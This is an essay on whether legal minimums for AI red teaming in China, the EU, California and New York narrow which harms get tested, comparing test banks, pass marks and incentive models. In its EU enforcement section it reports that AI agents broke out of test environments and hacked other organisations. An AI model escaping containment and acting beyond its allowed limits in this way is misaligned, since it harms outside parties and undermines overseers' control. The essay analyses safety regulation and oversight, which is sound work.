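# Compliance-driven AI red teaming: do regulatory minimums limit which harms are found?

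## Red teaming, legal minimums and the question of a ceiling

Red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI system produce harmful or faulty behaviour, to find its weaknesses before users encounter them. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do this work or work close to it. One, an outside expert who tested a government-built chatbot, described starting from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. The expert wrote prompts and checked whether the chatbot repeated any of the terms. A chatbot could tell a user to take a dangerous dose of medicine and still pass that check if its answer contained none of the listed terms.

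Laws and standards increasingly require red teaming, and a requirement needs some minimum so that people can tell who has met it. The worry is that organisations will treat the minimum as the whole job and stop looking for harms once they reach it. Ren and colleagues claim that organisations with regulatory responsibilities often default to "meeting the minimum thresholds for identifying AI-related harms", and leave broader or newer concerns unexamined. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar complaint that compliance with the European Union's AI Act "tends to become a binary tick-box activity". Compliance-driven red teaming, in this sense, is red teaming whose scope and stopping point depend on what a regulator will check. The complaint is plausible, but it combines several claims that need different evidence.

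### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming is much older than AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, date the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s. Besides playing the enemy, red teams attacked their own side's assumptions, and after the intelligence failures of the early 2000s the US Army taught red teaming at Fort Leavenworth as a discipline of critical thinking.

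Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency set up red teams to assess classified systems. In the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same. Practitioners distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, which systematically measures how far an attacker could exploit a target's exposed points. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that a red team also examines the people and procedures around the technology. To explain why, they quote a US Army handbook's statement that volatile situations demand "more than just a standard response from a checklist". Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. A test that a regulator checks is quite close to an audit, so red teaming for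 compliance is in tension with that warning.

Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018 and widened its task from security holes to failures such as offensive or false output. According to Singh and colleagues' chronology, in 2022 Google DeepMind used one language model to generate test cases for another, OpenAI had experts probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack a chatbot and let them decide what counted as harmful. In 2023, the organisers of a public competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, instead gave participants 21 vulnerabilities to find in models from eight developers. No law had required that list. People who run red-teaming exercises also write lists for their own reasons, so testing might still follow a list if no regulator had written one.

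Most red-teaming exercises with generative AI now follow the same steps. An organiser gives a group access to the system, asks it to elicit bad behaviour (usually by typing prompts), and then uses the results to repair the system and test later systems. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarks, which are standardised tests of a model, because red teamers imitate real attacks on a whole product.

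Red teaming entered American policy on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write guidelines for red teaming, and it required developers of the largest models to report their results. Until NIST had written its guidance, this requirement covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a handful of subjects, such as biological weapons and self-replication, so a company that had done no such testing had no such results to report. Singh and colleagues describe the order as requiring companies to red-team their models, which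 is broader than what the text says.

Critics at the time thought the order too vague. Feffer and colleagues pointed out that its definition left open which behaviours testers should look for, how they should organise the search, who should take part and what should happen to the findings. They warned that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". At a workshop on the NIST guidelines, one of them, Hoda Heidari, proposed that organisers name the system, the specific vulnerability and the criteria for success before an exercise begins. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) summarises the workshop.

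President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). A further order, published at the end of that month, told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one (Federal Register, 2025). Testing requirements remain elsewhere. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. China has had a national standard in force since November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), whose introduction refers to the need to establish "safety baselines". Making a vague duty precise is the obvious remedy, but it also gives organisations a point at which they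 have fulfilled the duty.

### Four things called a threshold

Writers on AI policy use "threshold" for at least four parts of a rule, and the worry about ceilings applies to only three of them.

The threshold that decides which developers a rule covers differs from the other minimums. Regulators usually state it as an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures: the EU presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and the Biden order set its reporting threshold at 10^26. These thresholds determine which companies have duties, but they don't specify where a covered company should look for harm or when it can stop.

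The list of harms determines where testers look. A listed harm is one that the applicable rule names, and any other harm is unlisted. Rules can also set how much testing a developer must do, in prompts, hours or rounds, and a pass mark, which is the share of test answers that must be acceptable for a system to comply. As summarised by the website Tech Jack Solutions, the Chinese standard sets both, requiring 1,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. A service could therefore give 100 unacceptable answers and still pass that part of the assessment.

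These parts limit a search in different ways. Suppose one rule lists thirty harms and requires ten prompts for each, while another lists only one of those harms and requires ten thousand prompts. A company that does exactly what the first rule requires will test for all thirty harms but find only what ten prompts for each can reveal. Under the second rule, it will know one harm very well and may know nothing about the other twenty-nine. Asking whether "the threshold" is too low therefore makes little sense without specifying which threshold is meant, such as the number of harms or the number of prompts per harm.

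Many rules define only some parts of a minimum. The interim reporting duty in the Biden order came with a list of subjects, but the order set no amount of testing and no pass mark. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, penalises developers only for failing to follow their own safety frameworks, not for missing a shared minimum. Each developer therefore writes its own minimum, and the question is whether that minimum is narrower than the testing it would have done anyway.

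### Floor or ceiling: three claims

A minimum threshold is the least that a rule accepts. It works as a floor if organisations go beyond it where that finds more harm, and as a ceiling if they stop at it. A minimum does not forbid extra testing, so whether it is a ceiling depends on what organisations do and cannot be determined from the text of the law. The same statutory minimum can be a floor for one company and a ceiling for another. It also matters whether further testing would find more harm, because a company that stopped at one thousand prompts has missed nothing if another ten thousand would have found nothing.

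The ceiling claim then comes apart into three:

1. Organisations test what the rule lists.
2. They stop at the required amount or score.
3. They would have looked more widely without the rule.

Saying that organisations test for the harms the rule lists is close to saying that they comply, so it is hardly a criticism on its own. Whether they stop at the required amount is a more serious question. In principle it is easy to check, since anyone with access to a company's test records could count the prompts and see which harms they concerned, but outsiders rarely have that access.

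Even complete records could not settle whether organisations would have looked more widely without the rule, because that question is about a world in which the rule does not exist. Suppose a rule lists five harms, and three companies test for exactly those five once it is in force. Without the rule, company A would have tested for those five and seven others, company B would have tested for the same five, and company C would have tested for none. An inspector who opened their files would find three identical programmes, even though the rule led A to test for seven fewer harms and C for five more, and changed nothing at B.

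Company C is a counterexample to the ceiling claim. Like a box-ticking firm, it tests only what the rule lists and stops where the rule lets it stop, but the rule did not narrow its search. Let U₁ be the number of unlisted harms that a company tests with the rule in force, and U₀ the number it would have tested without the rule. The claim is that U₁ is smaller than U₀, but observers only see U₁. U₁ is zero at all three companies, while U₀ is seven at A and zero at the other two. (These counts ignore how deeply a company tests each harm, but the same problem arises for depth.) U₁ could also be larger than U₀ if a company hires testers in order to comply and then has them test unlisted harms as well.

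The ceiling claim compares a rule with having no rule, whereas the complaint that the rule should have listed more harms compares it with a better rule. That complaint may well be true, since a law that listed ten harms would presumably have done more good at company C than one that listed five. But evidence for it is often presented as evidence for the ceiling claim.

Researchers can approximate the missing comparison by studying the same companies before and after a rule takes effect, or by comparing companies the rule covers with similar ones it does not. The coverage threshold helps with the second method, because developers just above and just below it may otherwise be much alike. Both methods are imperfect. Models, budgets and public pressure change over the same months as the law, and a developer that trains just under the threshold may have chosen to stay there. Testing without a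 legal list may be narrow too. Heidari warned at the Carnegie Mellon University workshop that a vague target "can backfire" and draw testers towards whatever risks are easiest to explore. If so, U₀ may be small even at companies that take the work seriously.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Legal texts show what a minimum contains, and therefore which ceilings are possible, but not how companies behave. Theoretical models can compare behaviour with and without a minimum. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a regulator who sets a minimum safety standard, a developer of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it, and compares the outcome with no regulation. Such a model can establish that a minimum would change effort under stated conditions, but not whether real companies meet those conditions. Interviews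 come closer to daily work, and researchers use them partly because they have little choice. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on 22 interviews, notes that industry red teaming often takes place in confidential settings. The interviewers based their questions on datasets and articles that participants had already published, to reduce idealised recall. A tester can report the list that a manager handed over, but would find it much harder to know what the employer would have done under a different law. A couple of dozen interviews also cannot establish how common a practice is across an industry.

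Experiments can make the comparison directly, but only on a small scale. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 versions of the written instructions while keeping the attacking model and method of attack fixed, so any difference in results is probably due to the instructions. However, the attackers were language models, with no employer or regulator to satisfy. Outsiders can also take a released model that has met a legal requirement and test it for harms the requirement doesn't list. A bad result shows that an unlisted harm got through, but the developer may have found the problem and released the model anyway. Developers' own disclosures, such as system cards (published reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards), are good evidence of any testing they describe beyond the required list. An omission is poor evidence that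 no such testing took place, because companies do not publish everything they do. Older regulated industries have years of records from before and after a rule took effect, which AI mostly lacks. Applying those records to AI means guessing how closely a carmaker facing a crash test resembles an AI developer facing a compliance test drawn from a question bank (a stored set of prompts).

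## What the rules require developers to test

China's standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, sets far more numerical requirements than the European or American rules. It applies to services offered to the public. The rules in the European Union, California and New York apply to a much smaller group, the developers of the most advanced models, and let those developers set most of the numbers themselves. Their lists of harms also overlap little with China's.

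### China's question bank

The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the standard jointly with China's national standards body. An appendix lists 31 safety risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, pornography and harmful false information
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as discrimination by ethnicity, age or occupation
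- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as endangering their health, defaming them or invading their privacy
- two failings that matter in sensitive services such as medical information: grossly inaccurate answers, and answers that contain no gross error but cannot help the user

Advice to take a dangerous dose of medicine can pass a check for sensitive terms, but it could fail here because endangering a person's health is a listed harm. The standard also keeps the older keyword method, requiring providers to compile a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. But it sets a minimum number of keywords per risk only for the first two groups of risks, so finding health harms depends mostly on the test questions.

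To run the test, a provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130 questions, so the provider chooses the subjects of the remaining 870. Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random and judge the model's answers by hand. They draw at least 1,000 again for automatic checks, using keywords or classifiers (models that sort text into categories). At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable in each round.

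The random draw leaves few questions on the smaller subjects. If a bank has exactly 2,000 questions and 20 of them concern danger to health, a draw of 1,000 will contain about ten of those, which is very few for a subject that ranges from drug doses to suicide. A political risk with the minimum of 50 questions will get about 25.

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks, so an answer whose only harm is unlisted counts towards the 90%. Because the pass mark covers the whole sample, the failures can all concern one risk. The mark also applies to the model's raw output, before any filter the provider adds, so users may see fewer bad answers than the score suggests.

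Two further tests measure how often the model refuses questions. The provider builds one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, and testers draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first bank and at most 5% of those from the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health, so a provider can't pass by making the model refuse everything that sounds political.

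Providers update all these banks at least once a month, and they repeat their safety assessment after important changes to the model. They must also monitor the running service and deal with the safety problems they find. Providers can discover harms this way that no test question covered, but only after users have encountered them.

The provider writes the assessment questions itself. Under the standard, it may also build a bank of questions that provoke risky output during training, use the bank "to optimize the model" and then test again. The standard doesn't require these questions to differ from the ones in the assessment, so a provider can train the model on a bank and draw the official sample from the same bank. Monthly updates help only if the new questions are unlike the old ones. The standard also serves as a reference for government departments and outside evaluators, and an evaluator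 who used new questions would get a more informative score.

Companies that have to pass this test helped to write it. The drafting organisations include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The developers may have favoured numbers they could already reach, but they also know better than most officials which tests are feasible, and the text doesn't show who argued for what.

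### The catch-all entries

The list of 31 is partly open-ended because four of its five groups end with a catch-all: other content that laws prohibit, other types of discrimination, other commercial violations and other infringements of people's rights. The other 27 entries each name a particular harm or failing.

These catch-alls count towards the 31, so each needs its own test questions. Two require at least 50 questions and two require at least 20, for a total of 140, or 7% of a bank of the minimum size. The standard thus sets a minimum number of questions about harms it doesn't name, which none of the European or American rules do.

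The required number is modest, and the extra questions must stay within their group's subject. A provider could meet the count by filling the discrimination catch-all with fifty questions about accents. Those questions might reveal a problem, but they would not lead anyone to test whether the model helps people write malware. A tester could class working malware as content prohibited by law, but only if a question in the bank elicited it.

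### A recommended standard with practical force

GB/T marks a recommended national standard, and the regulatory catalogue entry *China GB/T45654-2025 (Generative AI Security Standard)* classes this one as guidance. The 90% pass mark is in the main text, which states that providers "shall" ensure it, but the 31 risks, the size of the bank and the sample of 1,000 are in appendices labelled "for reference".

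The standard refines *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), from the national technical committee on cybersecurity (TC260). The earlier document was firmer on some of these points. It listed the same 31 risks in an appendix labelled "normative" and put the sample of 1,000 among its main requirements. It treated the size of the bank as a recommendation that could not affect the overall result. The 2025 standard barely changed the numbers but moved more of them into reference appendices.

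Neither document contains a fine. In practice, they are enforced through filing, the procedure by which a provider registers a generative AI service with the authorities. Under TC260's requirements, a provider that files should carry out the safety assessment, either itself or through an outside agency, and submit a report on it. If it does the assessment itself, the people responsible for the company, for the assessment and for its legal side must sign the report (one person may hold more than one of these roles). Under the same document, companies that build on someone else's foundation model should use one that has been through filing, so an unfiled model is also hard to sell to other developers.

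The 2025 standard continues this role. Its introduction lists filing and registration among its uses, particularly for services that can shape public opinion. Companies can't easily ignore a recommended standard when the office handling their filings uses it to assess them. Officials still have some discretion. Under TC260-003, a provider could report that it had failed a requirement, explain why, and offer proof that a different measure achieved the same effect. The CSET translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation's text write in a note that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release models.

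GB/T 45654-2025 also removed, without replacing it, the old document's clearest instruction to consider risks beyond the required tests. TC260 had told providers to "pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. It urged caution about systems that might deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, and it named malware and biological and chemical weapons as risks to focus on. But it set no test questions or pass mark for these risks, so providers could comply without testing for them.

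Other Chinese documents may partly fill the gap. According to TechTarget's *Developers facing a patchwork of competing AI safety regulations* (2026), China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 requires "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for autonomous operations. These stop a running system, but a service could have both without anyone having tested whether it deceives its users or helps them make a weapon.

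### Europe's four named risks

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" for the purpose of "identifying and mitigating systemic risks". A further clause requires providers to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level, including their sources". The article does not specify any particular harm, number of prompts or score. It calls for "standardised protocols and tools", which is somewhat at odds with adversarial testing because developers can prepare for a protocol that everyone follows.

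Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can comply with the Act by following the Code or demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. CSET calls the chapter "a minimum standard of practice". The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

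The European Commission's chapter has both a closed list and an open one. Signatories must always identify "the specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4", of which there are four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

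The open part begins with "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model and be systemic". Signatories start from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They draw on examples such as major accidents, discrimination, harm to privacy or the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. They must also consider past incidents, near misses and any relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. They then analyse the listed risks and decide which are systemic.

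That last step excludes many risks, because a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. For example, a chatbot might mark down older job applicants. Discrimination is among the Code's examples, so the developer has to consider it. But much weaker models can also discriminate by age, so the developer could conclude in good faith that this isn't a systemic risk and leave it out of the further analysis. The Chinese standard, by contrast, requires at least fifty questions on age discrimination in the question bank.

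Signatories then evaluate the model for each risk they have identified. These evaluations must include "open-ended testing" that looks for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This requirement applies within each risk, so testers examining cyber-attacks, for example, should try things that aren't in their script but don't have to look for unrelated harms.

Risks that a developer adds can also get lighter treatment than the four named ones. For each named risk, the developer must define measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. For an added risk, it may use other criteria if such levels are unsuitable. A developer with a limited testing budget would probably test the four named risks first.

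The Commission would have more trouble enforcing the open part, because it is much harder to show that a company should have thought of a risk nobody had named than to notice that it had never tested for biological weapons. The duty to consider incidents and official communications helps. If the AI Office tells developers about a new danger, they have to consider it when they compile their lists, even if the Code hasn't been amended. But the AI Office has to notice the danger first. In their statement on the final text, the chairs and vice-chairs complained that at the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier", and they recommended a foresight unit and more staff.

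### How much testing Europe requires

The European Commission's chapter requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out dangerous capabilities as the people who would plausibly misuse the model. It sets no minimum number of prompts. The standard is demanding and rises as attackers improve, but it is hard to check because nobody knows exactly how good the attackers are. The chapter gives one figure as an example, which is that evaluators should usually have at least 20 business days to design their tests, run them and analyse the results.

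Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them to the AI Office and adds a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Two companies could therefore get the same test results, reach different decisions and both comply.

The Code is stricter than the Act about who does the testing. The EU AI Act's *Recital 114*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, allows "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. Under the Code, signatories need qualified outside evaluators in addition to their own staff, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stays open for 20 business days. After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the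 version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Those evaluators could look for harms that the developer never listed.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can request information, demand access to models, order recalls and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. The first proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

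Loss of control and cyber-attacks are both on the Code's closed list, but it is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and they happened during testing. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach when the AI Office began its inquiries. Stanciuc recounts that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a developer can legally leave a listed harm unexamined until it prepares to release the model. The Code's signatories, however, commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

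### California and New York: a framework to write and follow

The American state laws start from a much narrower idea of harm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, concerns "catastrophic risk". Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the statutory definition: a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring "more than fifty people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

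- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyber-attack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was enacted with the same casualty and damage figures and essentially the same routes to harm.

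The words "single incident" exclude many harms. A chatbot that gave fatal medical advice to a hundred people in separate conversations would probably fall outside the definition, even if the deaths were foreseeable. Discrimination on any scale would probably fall outside it too.

New York rewrote its law before it took effect. The original bill used the term "critical harm", which *Guide to the RAISE Act* describes as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. After Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, an amendment repealed and replaced the whole article, according to the New York State Senate's text of the amendment. The amended definition covers somewhat smaller disasters. The codified version is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, last revised in April 2026.

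Under the law, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework, in which the company describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Neither New York nor California prescribes a set of test questions, a number of attempts or a score, so each developer sets its own legal minimum in its framework. A company that promises 500 hours of red teaming has a stricter minimum than one that promises 50.

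*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends this approach. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair objection to a fixed list. The Chinese standard, for example, has no entry for self-replicating AI. But under this approach a company can also leave a new harm out of its framework, and the state has no list of required tests to check the framework against.

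Publishing frameworks is supposed to put pressure on developers, since outsiders can read them and complain about what is missing. But developers in New York may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The state's public records law does not give outsiders access to incident reports either, according to Bot Mutiny.

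New York opened the act's registration portal on November 10, 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit for AI enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, IRMI explains. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027. California may soon require more, because Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state in September 2026 to explore mandating emergency shutdown mechanisms and more independent oversight of developers.

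### Lists that barely overlap

Whether the rules list a harm depends heavily on where the developer does business. Help with malware is a central concern in Europe. It is also one in New York and California if the attack is large enough and no human is overseeing it, but none of China's named entries clearly covers it. China's rules include questions specifically about age discrimination, Europe's list it as an example, and the American laws do not address it.

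Following the toughest rule everywhere works when the rules demand more or less of the same thing, but it does not work for China and Europe, because neither list contains the other. A company that met only the European Code could skip most of the Chinese list, and the Chinese standard requires no questions about losing control of a model. Some people in the industry expect companies to take this approach anyway. Bhagwat Swaroop, who runs the software company Sonatype, told TechTarget that businesses "built to the strictest standard" when American states passed different laws on data breaches, and he expects the same with AI.

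The comparison below covers the rules as of early December 2026. The European column combines the Act with the voluntary Code, so the detailed requirements might differ for a developer that complies another way.

| | China: GB/T 45654-2025 | EU: Article 55 and the Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Closed or open list** | 31 entries, four of them catch-alls | Four named risks plus an open category | Closed definition of catastrophic risk | Closed definition of catastrophic risk |
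| **Required amount** | Bank of at least 2,000 questions; samples of at least 1,000 (both "for reference") | No number of prompts; 20 business days given as an example | None; the developer's framework decides | None; the developer's framework decides |
| **Pass mark** | 90% acceptable answers; at least 95% and at most 5% on the two refusal tests | None in common; each developer sets and justifies its own criteria | None | None |
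| **Who tests** | The provider or an agency it hires; authorities may use the standard as a reference | The developer and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | The developer, as its framework provides | The developer, as its framework provides |
| **Penalty** | None in the standard; pressure comes through filing | Up to 3% of yearly sales | Up to $1 million per violation, as enacted | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
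| **Duty to look beyond the list** | At least 140 questions for the catch-alls; monitoring after release | Yes: identify other systemic risks and do open-ended testing within each | No general duty to test for other harms | No general duty to test for other harms |

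## Why a minimum might become a maximum: incentives and arithmetic

If developers stop at a legal minimum, the reason must be what further testing costs them and what they gain from it. Economists, sociologists and lawyers have proposed several such reasons, mostly with schools, factories and personnel departments in mind. Each holds only under certain conditions, and some economic theory suggests that companies would instead do more once a minimum exists.

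### Effort moves to the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay American teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

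In the model, the worker puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer can pay only for the measured task. If the tasks are substitutes, so that work on one makes work on the other more tiring, a higher reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. In the extreme case, where the cost depends only on total effort t₁ + t₂, any reward for the measured task drives t₂ to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do a certain amount of work willingly, so the worker would have done some of both for a fixed wage. If the tasks are complements, so that doing one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task increases effort on both.

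For an AI developer, testing for listed harms is the measured task, and testing for any others goes unmeasured. But a legal minimum is a milder incentive than pay by results. A teacher whose pay rises with every point students score always has a reason to drill them more. A developer gets nothing from the regulator for testing past the required amount, so the minimum can divert only as much effort from unlisted harms as it takes to meet it.

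The effect of a minimum depends heavily on costs, as an invented example shows. A company tests for two harms, one listed in a rule and one unlisted. Spending h hours on a harm is worth 10√h to the company, so later hours find less, and each hour costs 1. Another hour is worth about 5/√h, which equals its cost at h = 25. Without the rule, the company therefore spends 25 hours on each harm. The rule then requires 36 hours on the listed one.

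| | Hours on the listed harm | Hours on the unlisted harm | Total value of the testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Rule, flexible budget | 36 | 25 | 110 |
| Rule, budget fixed at 50 | 36 | 14 | 97 |
| Rule, flexible budget, unlisted testing costs 0.8 an hour | 36 | 39 | 122 |

With a flexible budget, the company pays for 11 more hours and tests the unlisted harm as much as before, since nothing about that harm has changed. With a fixed budget, it takes the 11 hours from testing the unlisted harm. This is crowding out, a fall in the testing of unlisted harms when effort moves to listed ones. In the last row, software and staff acquired for compliance make other testing cheaper, so the company does more of it, which is called spillover. All three companies comply by spending exactly 36 hours on the listed harm.

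A rule can crowd out some testing and still be worthwhile. Under the fixed budget, total value falls only from 100 to 97 when the two harms count equally. If the listed harm matters at least 26% more to the public than the unlisted one, the rule does good overall, even though it crowds out nearly half the testing of the unlisted harm.

Spillover also has to be fairly large to offset the effect of a fixed budget. The cost of unlisted testing would have to fall from 1 to 0.56 an hour for the remaining 14 units of money to buy 25 hours again. But if the new tools cut the cost of both listed and unlisted testing to 0.8 an hour, a company with a flexible budget would choose 39 hours for each harm, voluntarily exceeding the minimum.

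How much required testing displaces exploratory testing depends on how fixed the budget is. The budget is probably most rigid in the last weeks before a release, when time and skilled testers are scarce, and much less rigid over a year in which the company can hire. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A developer could similarly set up separate compliance and exploratory teams, but this would protect exploration only if managers didn't reassign exploratory testers whenever the compliance team fell behind.

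### Findings that can end up in court

Legal risk can also raise the cost of an hour of testing. Red teaming produces records that a plaintiff can use to argue that a company knew about a flaw and failed to act. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke acknowledge in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that this risk discourages companies from documenting their tests.

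Suppose the risk of such a lawsuit adds 0.25 to the cost of each hour spent testing for the unlisted harm. With a flexible budget, the company in the example would then spend 16 hours on it instead of 25. This reduction would occur with or without a testing rule, so it is not evidence that the rule acts as a ceiling. A rule contributes to the reduction only if it makes testing for listed harms legally safer than testing for unlisted ones, and American attorney-client privilege law may have that effect.

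Privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure in court if their purpose, or in most courts their main purpose, was legal advice. Eichen and colleagues think a court would probably protect red-teaming records if lawyers had directed the tests in order to advise on compliance with the law, and if the company had shared the results only with people who needed them. General performance tests that weren't tied to a particular law would be harder to protect. They recommend separate legal and business programmes, ideally with different staff. They cite a case involving the retailer Target, which ran two investigations after a data breach. The court treated the one directed by outside lawyers as privileged.

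A company that followed this advice would feel safest testing for harms that a law names and least safe with open-ended exploration, which is the testing most likely to find harms that nobody has listed. There are exceptions, because a harm missing from an AI safety rule may still fall under copyright or employment law, and lawyers can direct tests for those harms too.

The protection is also uncertain. When Eichen and colleagues wrote, during the Biden presidency, no court had directly ruled on privilege for AI red teaming. Privilege covers communications but not the facts in them, so opposing lawyers can ask employees what the system does even if the employees learned it from a protected report. Deliberately showing results to a regulator can waive the privilege, sometimes for related documents as well. The article advises disclosing little or nothing from the exercise to regulators or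 the public. A developer that tests widely and reports candidly may therefore face more legal risk than one that does neither.

Not testing is risky too, since a plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have tested. Users may find the harm anyway, and a company that finds it first can fix it. Legal doctrine alone doesn't settle which risk matters more to company lawyers.

### Commercial reasons to go further

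Companies also gain from quality that no rule requires. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises Klein and Leffler's earlier model of reputation. Sellers in that model expect to keep charging more than an extra unit costs to make, and they keep quality high to avoid losing those future profits. Similarly, an AI developer with paying customers may lose business if its chatbot insults one of them and the screenshot spreads, whether or not insults were on a regulator's list.

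Reputational pressure depends on customers finding out about harms. Few job applicants will learn that a model marked them down for their age, so fear for its reputation gives a developer little reason to test for age bias. It also gives little reason to look for harms so rare that they may not appear before the model is replaced.

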